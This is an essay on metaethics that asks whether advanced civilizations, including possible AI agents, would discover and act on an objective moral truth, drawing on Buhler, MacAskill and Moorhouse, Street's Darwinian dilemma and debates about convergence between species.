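# Would Advanced Civilizations Act on an Objective Moral Truth?

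## What would it take for a civilization to act on a moral truth?

Some people who think about the long-term future expect a sufficiently advanced civilization to discover what is objectively right and then do it. They reason by analogy with science. A civilization able to travel between stars would surely know more physics than humans do, and if there are also moral facts, it may seem natural that it would know more of those too and act on them. Whether they are right is a question about metaethics (the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true) and about what minds and societies do with what they learn.

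The civilization could consist of our descendants, who might by then have redesigned their bodies or moved their minds into computers. It could also be a species from another planet, a society of artificial agents, or a single artificial agent powerful enough to run everything. People usually imagine a civilization that can settle other star systems, so that its choices decide what a large region of space contains.

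### Moral realism and its rivals

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If slavery is wrong, then on this view it was wrong even in societies where everybody approved of it. Dancy (2011) writes in *Moral realism* that agreement can no more make an action right than it can make a bomb safe. Some philosophers use the label more loosely. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's *Moral Realism* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts as a realist anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further condition that some accounts add. The hope that advanced civilizations would act on a moral truth depends on this condition, because the hope concerns a truth that beings with very different minds could all find. Here "the moral truth" means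 whatever realism says is true about what is good or right, and one can use the term without believing that it refers to anything.

Noncognitivists deny that moral claims state facts. Richard Joyce describes A. J. Ayer's version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. On Ayer's view, saying that stealing money is wrong is roughly like saying "stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. The speaker expresses a feeling, which is neither true nor false. If noncognitivists are right, an advanced civilization might refine its feelings, but it would have no moral facts to discover.

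Error theorists agree with realists that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts. But they think the attempt always fails, because nothing in the world makes such claims true. Joyce compares the error theorist to an atheist, who accepts that believers mean "God exists" as a statement of fact but thinks it is untrue.

Subjectivists hold that moral claims are true or false relative to someone's attitudes. In Joyce's example, a diamond's being worth $1,000 depends on what people think, unlike its being made of carbon, but a buyer can still know the price. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is morally better than another from your standpoint if and only if you prefer it. More careful versions appeal to what you would prefer after idealised reflection. (Joyce calls the wider family "non-objectivism" and keeps "subjectivism" for a narrower thesis about what moral sentences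 mean.) A civilization could discover truths of this kind about itself, and neighbours with different preferences might discover different ones.

### The hope

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, calls the hope "Discoverable Moral Reality". The argument is that if there are moral facts that hold regardless of anyone's stance, future beings may discover them and put them into practice. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) lists it among six arguments that human expansion into space would be good on balance. The others include historical progress and people's tendency to want good more than bad.

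His one consideration in support is that human value systems strongly resemble one another, for instance in treating suffering as bad. This resemblance may point to a moral reality, or at least to moral convergence, meaning that agents with different starting points come to hold the same moral views. He also gives two considerations against the argument. Moral facts may not exist, and if they do, we may not care about them. If people discovered something that matched their idea of a moral fact very well, and it dictated the creation of suffering, they might still decline to create any. He adds that moral facts could be so unlike anything now known that nobody should be very confident how they would respond to them.

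The supporting point is weaker than it looks, and the words "at least" already qualify it considerably. All the value systems compared belong to one species with one evolutionary history, which could explain their resemblance without any moral reality. Anthis does not advocate the argument either. He finds a discoverable moral reality implausible and doubts that he would act on one if it were discovered.

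The computer engineer Wei Dai describes six possibilities in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. In the first, which he does not claim is true, there are facts about what preferences one should have, just as there may be facts about which theory of rational choice one should use, and species that build intergalactic civilizations tend to discover all of these facts. Agents with arbitrary goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, still arise occasionally, but they remain a minor presence or lose out to more sophisticated minds. In the second, most intelligent beings have a part of the mind that can find moral facts and be motivated by them, but that part shares control with others, so the civilization compromises between the moral truth and its own idiosyncrasies. In the remaining four, there are no facts about what everyone should value, and in one of these, what a person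 values after reflection can depend on whether she drank a cup of coffee before she started.

Few people seem to have defended the hope at length. Jim Buhler, who set out to criticise it, reported that he had picked it up from conversations and half-remembered podcasts and could not find a text that developed it. But it is apparently common. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse mention that a surprising number of people who commented on their drafts held a strong form of it. These people thought that under the right conditions even a global dictator would have a good chance of figuring out what makes the future valuable, coming to want it and mostly bringing it about.

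### Seven conditions

Buhler (2023), in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen*, breaks the hope into seven conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and to recognise it as the moral truth.
3. The civilization finds something that it recognises as the moral truth.
4. It accepts what it has found, unconditionally, even if the content is highly counterintuitive.
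5. What it has found really is the moral truth.
6. It succeeds in acting accordingly.
7. It keeps to this forever.

Buhler wrote the list to help predict which values powerful civilizations are likely to have, as part of a sequence of posts called *What values will control the Future?* (2023). He first called the post "It Doesn't Matter what the Moral Truth might be" and changed the title when he saw that readers could take it as a claim about what matters. Someone can accept his whole argument about what civilizations will do and still think that people ought to look for the moral truth and follow it.

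A hypothetical civilization helps distinguish the conditions. It has settled a few hundred star systems, and its people care about many things besides how anyone feels, such as old forests that nobody visits, the records of dead languages, and promises to ancestors. Then some of its philosophers claim that only conscious experience matters in itself, and that everything else has value or disvalue only through what somebody feels.

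Suppose that there is no moral truth. The civilization can still debate the claim conscientiously, come to believe it, rebuild its settlements around it and never waver, but it will not have acted on a moral truth, because there was none. Some of the other conditions then fail too, since nobody can find what does not exist, though the later conditions are more separable from the first. Buhler is fairly friendly to the first condition, at least in the form that the example gives it. He finds it plausible that some experiences are objectively good or bad in themselves, and is highly sceptical only of moral truths that do not depend entirely on sentience, the capacity to feel.

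The philosophers' claim could also be true but impossible for the civilization to discover. Nothing it could observe or work out by reasoning would favour the claim over a rival, such as the view that satisfied preferences matter even when nobody feels the satisfaction. Realism does not rule this out. As Joyce points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more firmly a fact is independent of our thinking, the easier it is to imagine that all of us are wrong about it. The chapter *Ethics: How Hard Can It Be?* notes that there is nothing paradoxical in supposing that the continuum hypothesis, a problem about the sizes of infinite sets, might lie beyond human understanding, but many people find it strange that true moral principles might. Buhler sees no reason to assume that the moral truth can be found, especially if it is more complicated than "pleasure is good and suffering is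 bad".

The third way to fail is to not find a truth that is within reach. The philosophers' work might sit in an archive while the civilization puts its best minds into engineering. One reader of Buhler's post replied that richer civilizations have more to spend on the search, which is true, but they also have to want to spend it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people today do not generally act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality, or especially keen to find out. They note that politicians pick advisers who already share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. A civilization with brilliant advisers could do the same.

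The fourth condition is that a civilization must let the claim govern its actions, not just believe it. Suppose the proof is clear and everyone understands it, but people refuse to act on it once they realize that forests would have to be cleared wherever the land could support more happy minds. The writer Tomasik takes roughly this attitude in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*. He says he would read a book containing the moral truth out of interest, but "I wouldn't feel obligated to follow its commands." Because Buhler says "unconditionally," a civilization that used half its territory to support happy minds and kept the other half as forest would not meet this condition.

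All four conditions can hold while the civilization believes something false. Suppose that old forests really do have moral value of their own. The civilization could have discovered this, but it weighed the arguments wrongly, settled on the claim about experience, accepted what it would have to give up, and cleared the trees. Buhler calls this a normative mistake. To the civilization, it might feel no different from success. Dancy stresses that people can think as carefully and honestly as they like and still reach the wrong answer.

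The next kind of mistake is practical. The claim is true and the civilization has accepted it, but it must still work out which physical systems have experiences. If it adopts a mistaken theory of consciousness, it could build trillions of digital minds that report delight and feel nothing. Practical and normative mistakes are harder to separate than the list suggests. Forethought's essay describes two people who both accept classical utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. They still have to agree on which sizes and types of brain produce happiness most efficiently, and on which experiences are best. An error about the brains would be practical. But which experiences are best seems to be a further ethical question, so a civilization could accept the right general principle and still make a normative mistake about what counts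 as the best experience.

A civilization must also keep acting on the moral truth over time. It might do so for ten thousand years, until settlers in distant systems begin to treat the number of minds as the goal and stop asking what those minds feel. This change, called value drift, comes from new generations and customs rather than from an argument. Selection could favor the same change if settlements that want only to expand outgrow the others, and Buhler relies on that possibility more than on any other.

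He concludes that the seven are unlikely to all be true at once. He attaches no numbers to them, and he says he wrote the post quickly and without thorough feedback. The list is useful even to readers who don't share his pessimism.

In the best reply to the post, Dai suggested that a civilization may be unable to become truly powerful without being good at philosophy and generally motivated by its results. If so, powerful civilizations would also tend to have moral insight. Buhler said this made him update his view, and he conceded that the most powerful civilizations might plausibly overcome the last five hurdles. He still thought that powerful civilizations with other aims would not be rare, and he held that capability makes no difference to the first two hurdles.

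That seems right for the first condition but only partly right for the second. No amount of intelligence can bring a moral truth into existence, but whether it is possible to find one may well depend on who is looking, because a truth could be beyond human minds and within reach of better ones. The second condition is independent of capability only if "possible" means possible for some mind, however capable.

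### Wanting to do what is right, whatever it is

The fourth condition involves a distinction philosophers make between *de re* and *de dicto* motivation. A person is motivated *de re* when she wants particular things that she takes to be good, and *de dicto* when she wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Alice, who helps the poor and believes that this is best. If she would keep doing the same thing after learning that something else was better, her motivation is *de re*. If she would switch to the better option, she is motivated at least partly *de dicto*, and so also has a reason to find out what is best.

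The hope depends heavily on the second kind. In the invented civilization, people who love happy minds would do as the philosophers say, but only because what they love happens to match the truth. People who love forests would do the opposite. A discovery in ethics can change what people do only if they already want to act on it, whatever it requires, or if learning of it makes them want to.

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a standard they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It holds if, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and would be significantly motivated to promote it *de dicto*, that is, because it is good. Conditions are reasonably good if there are no major obstacles that would block a mostly great future even if most people wanted one.

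Accuracy in this sense covers Buhler's first, second, third and fifth conditions, except that MacAskill and Moorhouse do not require realism. If subjectivism is correct, "accurate" can mean agreement with what one's own idealised self would judge, so their question still applies even if there is no moral truth in the realist's sense. The motivational part corresponds to the fourth condition. It is weaker, because it requires only significant motivation rather than unconditional acceptance, but it is more explicit about the kind of motivation required.

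None of Buhler's seven conditions corresponds to "widespread". He writes "they" throughout, as if a civilization decided as one person, and only afterwards asks what happens when some groups adopt the truth and others do not. In the invented civilization, a few philosophers might meet all seven conditions and still have no say over any star system.

The sixth and seventh conditions lie mostly outside the standard. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a mostly great future would follow from the convergence they describe, and they deal separately with "blockers" that could prevent it. One is that evolutionary forces, rather than anyone's deliberate choice, determine the future. Another is early lock-in, in which values or institutions can no longer change much by the time anyone is able to bring about a mostly great future. The danger of lock-in is in tension with Buhler's demand that a civilization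 keep to the truth forever. The seventh condition requires permanence, but permanence is disastrous if it comes before the third and fifth conditions are met. The civilization in the example has to stay open to argument until it learns whether the forests matter, and then hold to the answer permanently.

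## Is there a moral truth, and could anyone discover it?

The first two conditions on Buhler's list are that there is a moral truth and that it is possible to find and recognise it. These are separate conditions, though people often treat them as one. Someone can believe that there is a moral truth and that nobody could ever know what it is.

A fact can exist and still be impossible to discover. There is presumably a fact about what a particular Neanderthal ate on the day she died, but if the meal left no trace, no amount of intelligence will recover it. With moral facts, the worry is instead that they might have no connection with anything that shapes moral beliefs, so a mind that got them right would have done so by luck. A realist who hopes for discovery therefore has to explain both why anyone should think there are moral facts and how a mind could be right about them without luck. The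 explanation depends on what sort of facts they are.

### Three views of what moral facts are

Naturalists think that moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H2O. Injustice, for example, might be a complicated natural property of societies. If so, inquirers could study it through any effects it has, such as unrest. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) describes the method that naturalists such as Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink recommend. Inquirers start from the moral judgements that seem most secure, such as that Hitler was morally depraved, and try to make them cohere with one another and with the best scientific picture of the world. A good enough theory might then reveal which natural property wrongness is, though some naturalists doubt that anyone will ever be able to specify it.

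Non-naturalists such as Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau think that moral facts are not reducible to natural facts and do not cause anything. No instrument could detect such facts, so people could know them only by thinking. Some moral claims are supposed to seem true to anyone who fully understands them, roughly as it seems true that nothing can be red and green all over. One of Derek Parfit's examples was that we always have a reason to want to avoid agony. People can then reflect on whether less obvious claims fit with claims like this one.

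In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that goodness and badness are part of how pleasure and pain feel. On her view, people get the concept of goodness from feeling it, as they get the concept of red from seeing red things, and they feel goodness itself in a pleasant experience, not a sign of it. This can be counted as naturalism, since experiences are part of the natural world, but it differs on how people know what is good or bad, because someone with a headache feels its badness directly and does not have to infer it from anything else.

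Perhaps a man can know by introspection that his own headache is bad. But Rawlette needs arguments beyond introspection to show that other people's headaches are bad in the same way, that everyone's headaches count equally, and that nothing except experience has value.

### How many philosophers are realists

In the latest PhilPapers survey, from October and November 2020, 1,719 philosophers answered a question about moral realism and anti-realism. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% accepted or leaned towards realism, 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and the rest gave some other answer. The organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. They drew the sample from philosophy departments in English-speaking countries and from philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. About 80% of respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition.

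Of the 1,024 who answered a more detailed question, 32% chose naturalist realism and 27% chose non-naturalism. Realists therefore disagree about how anyone could know the moral facts they believe in. Another 21% chose constructivism, which ties moral truth to what agents would accept from some suitable standpoint. Some constructivists call themselves realists, but most would not count as realists in the sense that matters here, because they make moral truth depend on attitudes. Overall, 52% chose only naturalist realism or only non-naturalism, the two clearly realist options.

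These figures are some reason not to dismiss realism, but they are not strong evidence for it, because nobody can independently check whether philosophers' opinions on such questions tend towards the truth. The question was also only about whether moral facts exist, so a philosopher who believes they do but thinks humans are hopeless at finding them would have given the same answer as one who expects steady progress.

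### Disagreement and queerness

The best-known case against moral facts is in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), where J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, gave two main arguments.

Mackie began with the great variation in moral codes between societies and periods. He knew that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But scientists usually disagree because they have to speculate beyond inadequate evidence, and Mackie thought moral disagreement had a different source. He thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. If moral beliefs mostly reflect ways of life, one can explain the variation without supposing that every society perceives the same values and most perceive them badly.

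Realists reply that a lot of moral disagreement comes from disagreement about other things. Two societies that both think it wrong to harm the dead may treat corpses very differently because they disagree about what harms the dead. Self-interest also distorts judgement more in ethics than in chemistry. Some disagreements might persist even among fully informed and perfectly impartial people, but this would not show that there is no fact about who is right. Mathematicians have proved that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the continuum hypothesis. Of the 478 philosophers who answered PhilPeople's question about it, 38% still accepted or leaned towards the view that it is definitely true or definitely false, while 29% accepted or leaned towards the view that it is neither.

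That reply rescues the existence of moral facts by making them harder to know. If fully informed and impartial people could still disagree, then at least some of them would be wrong and would have no obvious way of finding out. (Whether separate civilizations would in fact agree is a further question.)

Mackie's other argument is that objective values would be "queer", meaning utterly unlike anything else in the universe. He thought that an objective value, by its nature, would have to give anyone who knew about it a reason to pursue it and motivate them to do so. Nothing in physics or biology is like this. It is also unclear how such a value would be connected to ordinary facts, such as what the "because" refers to when people say that an act is wrong because it is cruel. And since the senses don't detect such values, people would need some special faculty to know about them.

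A naturalist can answer by giving up the claim that moral facts have a built-in pull. If wrongness is a complicated natural property, someone could recognise it and not care, and then it is no stranger than other complicated properties. Non-naturalists more often answer that we already accept other facts that are just as strange. Fossils give people a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, for example, and no instrument detects that reason either. Anyone who says that we *ought* to reject moral facts because they are strange seems to be relying on a fact of the same kind. Mackie replied that we should try to explain such things in ordinary empirical terms and give up any that we can't explain.

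The comparison shows that strangeness alone should not settle the matter. But it does not explain how people come to know non-natural facts, and Street's argument relies on the lack of such an explanation.

Melis Erdur, in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism*, has a different objection to the existence claim. Many philosophers accept realism despite its difficulties because they think only an independent moral reality can give morality a firm ground. If what is wrong depends on our judgements, they ask, would genocide be fine if most people approved of it? Erdur thinks realists face the same kind of question. In her view, they are committed to saying that slavery is ultimately wrong because an independent reality dictates it, and what such a reality dictates seems as irrelevant to the evil of slavery as an opinion poll. A realist can answer that slavery is wrong because of what it does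 to the people enslaved, and that realism only adds that this would be so whatever anyone thought. Erdur doubts that this moral explanation can be separated so neatly from the appeal to an independent reality. The realist's answer seems good enough to defend realism, but it leaves the view with less of a moral advantage than its supporters often claim.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street challenges the view that some truths about value, including moral ones, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She uses "evaluative attitudes" to mean desires, approval and disapproval, and judgements about what one has reason to do. She first argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on these attitudes.

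People could have held any of endless possible values, but the widespread ones are largely those that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. A creature that did things because they endangered its life, or attacked others because they were its kin, would soon have no descendants. Almost everywhere, people think that their children's survival is good, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour is a reason to do one in return. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

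Street argues that natural selection directly shaped basic tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, rather than worked-out judgements such as "one ought to return favours". These tendencies in turn shaped the judgements people make once they have language and can reflect. People can disown their basic tendencies. But if humans had evolved more like lions, among whom males often kill cubs that are not theirs and females mate with them soon afterwards, the moral views that people reached on reflection would probably look very different. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and she argues only for what one might conclude in philosophy if the facts are roughly as she supposes.

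The realist now has to say how the influence of natural selection relates to the independent truths about value. Street argues that it is unacceptable either to deny a relation or to claim one.

If evolution's influence on our values had no relation to the truth about value, trusting those values would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Our values might match the truth by chance, but that would be very unlikely given how many other values are possible, so most of our judgements about value would probably be false.

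One objection is that people have criticised their inherited values for thousands of years and may have corrected them. Street agrees that reflection has changed a great deal. But reflecting on a value means testing it against other values, which come from the same source. If nearly all the starting judgements are mistaken, people who reflect are checking mistaken judgements against other mistaken judgements.

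If instead there is a relation, the obvious proposal is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account. Parfit suggested that humans might have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as giraffes were for their long necks. But the tracking account is a scientific hypothesis and has to be judged against others.

Street's rival hypothesis is the "adaptive link account". A Venus flytrap responds to an insect's landing by closing, which is useful to the plant. Similarly, the judgement that one should return favours links being helped to helping back. People who made this judgement did well because of what it led them to do, whether or not it was true. This hypothesis is simpler because it does not need independent truths about value. It is also clearer because it does not have to explain how knowing such truths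 would help survival. Knowing that a predator is coming has an obvious benefit, but it is hard to see the benefit of knowing a non-natural fact about value, which cannot harm anyone.

The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to treat members of other groups worse than members of their own, which makes sense if the tendency helped their ancestors to favour relatives and likely partners. The tracking account explains this badly, since many people who have thought about it now believe that belonging to another group is no reason for worse treatment. The adaptive link account can also explain why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, since that judgement would have been useless. A defender of tracking can only say that the judgement is false.

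Street concludes that realism is wrong. In her view, value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things, so it is no surprise that broken bones are bad for us and that evolution led us to think so. She thinks we can still make mistakes, because some of our judgements would not survive scrutiny in light of our other judgements.

Street rejects the "no relation" answer because it implies that most of our judgements are false, which she finds far-fetched. Someone who accepts that implication can remain a realist, believing that there is a moral truth but that humans have almost no idea what it is. For the hope about advanced civilizations, this would be nearly as bad as there being no moral truth, because the argument also applies to other creatures. Street says the dilemma is not distinctly Darwinian. It arises for any large causal influence on a creature's values, as long as the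 best explanation of that influence does not mention moral facts. An alien species would have its own evolutionary history, and a civilization that had redesigned its minds would have done so according to the values it already had.

### Replies to Street

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015), Marc Artiga defends the tracking account by arguing that the three main objections to it fail. More often, realists try to explain how we could be right about value without tracking anything.

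The best-known version is David Enoch's, in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards judgements that promoted survival, and so towards thinking well of survival and whatever serves it. If survival is good, those judgements will tend to be true, even though no moral fact caused them and selection did not favour anyone for seeing moral facts. The goodness of survival is thus a third factor that explains why our beliefs and the moral facts tend to agree. Street had claimed that a realist who asserts any relation between selection and the moral facts has to say that selection favoured people who saw those facts, and Enoch's account looks like a counterexample. Enoch concedes that some luck remains, since evolution might have pushed us towards valuing something worthless, but he considers this a modest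 drawback.

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Knut Olav Skarsaune (2011) considers what follows if a normative claim is true and if it is false. To take pain as a rough example, if pain really is bad, then creatures that evolved to think so are right. If it is not, then evolution misled them, and a realist is right to admit it. Skarsaune concludes that in either case the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about knowledge that realists already had.

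Critics object that such replies assume what is in question, because Enoch can know that survival is good only by relying on the evolved judgements under suspicion. His defenders can answer that every defence of a way of knowing is somewhat circular. For example, nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without looking at something.

That answer may be fair for a human who wants to know whether she can go on trusting her moral beliefs, but it helps much less in predicting what civilizations will discover. Intelligent descendants of lion-like animals could give the same explanation of their own beliefs, starting from the assumption that it is good for strong males to replace the offspring of weaker ones. Their beliefs would match their supposed moral facts just as well. Enoch's explanation shows how a species could know the moral truth without a miracle, but it gives that species no way to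 tell whether it knows the truth or has merely evolved to be satisfied with its own values.

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend a moral principle that they think evolution cannot explain. The principle comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, and it holds that, from an impartial point of view, the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Natural selection should have favoured concern for relatives, partners and perhaps one's own group, but not equal concern for strangers on another continent. Yet careful thinkers in several traditions have arrived at something like this principle. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that these thinkers reached it through reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways but also lets people see truths that don't help their genes spread.

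This reply supports the hope that advanced civilizations would discover moral truth, since an alien species that reasons well could presumably reach the same principle. But Street rejects the general idea that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability. She argues that an ability to detect independent truths about value would have to be highly specialised, like an eye, and that such things do not arise by accident. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would say that ordinary reasoning is enough, without any special organ.

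Guy Kahane raised the other difficulty in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). The principle of impartiality requires weighing everyone's good equally but does not specify what anyone's good is. Evolution can explain the belief that pain is bad and pleasure is good about as easily as it could explain any belief. If evolutionary explanations discredit beliefs, they discredit that one, leaving the principle intact but with no goods to weigh.

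Rawlette's view could fill this gap, because she thinks that people know pain is bad by feeling it, not through an evolved judgement about it. Street had already argued against this kind of view. Patients sometimes report that after taking certain drugs they have the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If pain is just the sensation, then a patient who enjoyed it because of some new drug would still have a reason to stop it, which seems implausible. Evolution would also plainly explain why creatures dislike the sensations that come with torn flesh. If pain has to include minding the sensation, then its badness depends on the creature's attitude, and Street counts this as anti-realism.

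Rawlette can accept that pain includes minding, in the sense that it feels bad. Whether this makes her an anti-realist depends partly on how one defines realism. Many realists, including Nagel and Parfit, meant that the badness of pain does not depend on anyone's *opinion* of pain, not that pain would be bad even if it did not hurt. By that standard, "this feels awful, and its feeling awful is bad whatever anybody thinks about it" is a realist claim. This seems to be the realist's best answer to the dilemma, at least about a subject's own pain, but it covers only a small part of morality. Someone could agree that agony is bad for whoever is in it and still not know whether she has any reason to care about the agony of others, and she cannot learn this from her own feelings.

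De Lazari-Radek and Singer also compare ethics with mathematics. Evolution did not select anyone for proving theorems about infinite sets, yet mathematicians seem to know such theorems. People might likewise be able to know moral truths that evolution did not select them to discover.

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has pointed out that simple arithmetic could have helped our ancestors survive even if numbers do not exist independently of us. Someone who saw one lion go behind a rock and then another, and who thought that one and one make none, would have died. But they would have died because there was a lion behind the rock, and another lion, and they were not the same lion, which can be true without independent mathematical objects. Likewise, returning favours can be useful without independent moral facts. So if Street's argument defeats moral realism, it seems to threaten realism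 about mathematics as well.

Realists make a similar point about reasons for belief. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, gives a common version: Street's argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief, and hardly anyone can accept that such reasons depend on our attitudes. This objection has limited force against Street, who writes in a note that she thinks the dilemma extends to reasons for belief.

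The comparison with mathematics also fails when a civilization has to decide what to do. When mathematicians found that several geometries are consistent, they could study all of them without choosing a true one, and physicists could use whichever fitted. Clarke-Doane observes that practical questions can't be settled this way. Suppose that clearing the invented civilization's old forests is required under one consistent system of moral claims and forbidden under another. The civilization could study both systems, but it would still have to decide whether to clear the forests.

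### What a more capable inquirer could find out

If naturalism is true, goodness is a natural property, and a very capable civilization would have a large advantage in studying it. It would know far more about minds and societies, and it could measure the property where humans cannot, such as in creatures whose behaviour we do not understand. But it would first have to know which property goodness is. Street argues that naturalists identify the property by relying on moral judgements they already have, so the dilemma arises again for those judgements. A civilization with different starting judgements could settle on a different property, measure it perfectly and see no sign of a mistake. Some naturalists would say that the word "good" refers to one property when we use it and another when that civilization does. Then neither side is wrong, but there is no single truth for both to discover.

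For non-naturalists, an advanced civilization's advantage would be that it could think better. In population ethics, for example, which concerns how to compare futures with different numbers of people in them, human philosophers have proved that several principles most people find compelling cannot all be true. A more capable mind could find many more such conflicts and see consequences that would take humans centuries to work out, but it could not determine by logic alone which principle to give up. It might also have intuitions that humans lack, and a claim no human could understand might seem as obvious to it as the badness of agony seems to us. If non-naturalism is right, such an intuition could be knowledge, but it could also be a quirk of how the mind was built, and the mind would need some way to tell which it was.

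On Rawlette's view, a civilization could learn things about value that humans cannot, because it could have experiences that humans cannot have. There may be pleasures and pains that no human nervous system can produce, and someone who has never felt anything like them does not know how good or bad they are. A civilization that could alter its own brains could find out. It might also compare the pains of different creatures by feeling each and remembering them. But it could not learn from experience that only experiences matter. To establish that the old forests have no value of their own, it would need another kind of argument, and it would be relying on reflection and intuition again.

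## Would separate civilizations reach the same moral conclusions?

If a civilization has to rely on its own reflection and intuitions, it matters whether others relying on theirs would reach the same moral conclusions. Charles Darwin doubted that they would. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he thought that any social animal that became intelligent enough would acquire some sense of right and wrong, but not necessarily ours. He had hardly any doubt that if humans grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, among which workers kill their brothers and queens kill rival queens, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

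Henry Sidgwick objected to Darwin that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question." Darwin replied in his second edition that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bees' method would be any milder. Darwin's claim was mainly about what the bees would feel, while Sidgwick's was about what they would come to think if they reasoned well. The hope that advanced civilizations would reach the same moral conclusions depends on Sidgwick being right, since nobody expects every species to start out with the same feelings.

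### Is rape wrong on Andromeda?

The philosopher Michael Ruse considered this question in "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" (1985). Asla (2017) reports that Ruse doubts whether the prohibition of rape would hold on every planet, but suggests that humans and aliens might share the greatest happiness principle. The prohibition may depend on humans having two sexes. A species that reproduced by releasing spores would have no use for it, but could still agree that rape is wrong among humans because of what it does to the victims. Civilizations can therefore follow different rules while holding the same principle, so it may be hard to tell from their rules whether their principles differ.

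In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson (1986) find it easy to conceive of an intelligent species that considers cannibalism, incest and the killing of parents highly moral. They conclude that no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species. Sommers reports in *An Interview with Michael Ruse* that Ruse calls morality "an invention of the genes rather than of humans."

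The example does not establish that conclusion, because a species could feel certain of its code and be wrong. Ruse and Wilson also argue, much as Street does, that we would still believe in right and wrong even if there were no objective morality. But this argument challenges our knowledge of moral truths more directly than their existence.

Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees that human morality comes from an evolved capacity, much as Darwin proposed, but argues that a radically different moral system is impossible, even for aliens.

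### What agreement would be evidence of

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought that deep disagreement under these conditions would threaten his own kind of realism, because anyone who claimed to see moral truths would have to explain why she could see them and the others could not. Parfit was mostly concerned with disagreements between humans, so applying his claim to a species as different from us as intelligent bees is a large extrapolation.

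Suppose that people did come to agree. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays defending moral anti-realism, lists three objections to taking this as proof of realism:

1. Nobody has defined "ideal conditions" or "sophisticated reasoners" precisely, and small changes in the definition might decide whether the reasoners agree.
2. The reasoners might simply happen to share the same subjective values.
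3. What seems self-evident changes over time, and sophisticated reasoners from the seventeenth century might reject what seems self-evident to us.

Gloor still thinks agreement would be surprising and important. If people reached the same conclusions under many different versions of ideal conditions, the exact definition of those conditions would not matter much. They would also have learned that reflection leads them all to those conclusions, whatever the deeper explanation. As for the seventeenth century, he thinks morality involves some kind of impartiality, so past thinkers who were not trying to be impartial were answering a different question. Those who were trying often did well by today's standards. Jeremy Bentham, for example, argued for women's equality and for decriminalising homosexual acts.

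A problem with this last answer is that if only impartial thinkers count, their agreement about impartiality is unsurprising. A bee that sincerely believed in killing its brothers might not qualify as a moral reasoner, in which case its disagreement could not count against convergence.

Gloor's second objection is part of the wider problem that agreement can have several causes. Civilizations might agree because they have all found the truth, but also because their minds are alike, because they face the same practical pressures, or because they influence one another.

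Colour words show how much agreement a shared psychology can produce. Ruse and Wilson describe an experiment in which native speakers of twenty languages placed their colour terms on a chart of the visible spectrum. Many of the languages had independent origins, yet the terms fell into four clusters, at blue, green, yellow and red. In a second experiment, Dani volunteers in New Guinea learned invented colour words about twice as fast when the words matched these clusters. Light itself has no boundaries between these colours, since its wavelength varies continuously. People agree because their eyes and brains divide the spectrum in the same way. Ruse and Wilson think human moral codes resemble one another for the same kind of reason.

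Practical pressures could produce moral agreement even between species. In *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, Holmes Rolston suggests that a revealing question to ask aliens might be whether one should tell the truth, keep promises or be just, rather than what the value of pi is. He thinks the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. But a species whose members could never rely on one another's word would have trouble building a radio telescope, so we should expect any aliens we hear from to have some norm of honesty, whether or not there is a moral truth.

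Pressure to conform can lead societies to share moral views, but only if they are in contact. People who at first conform only outwardly may later change their beliefs, or their children may. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a divine revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

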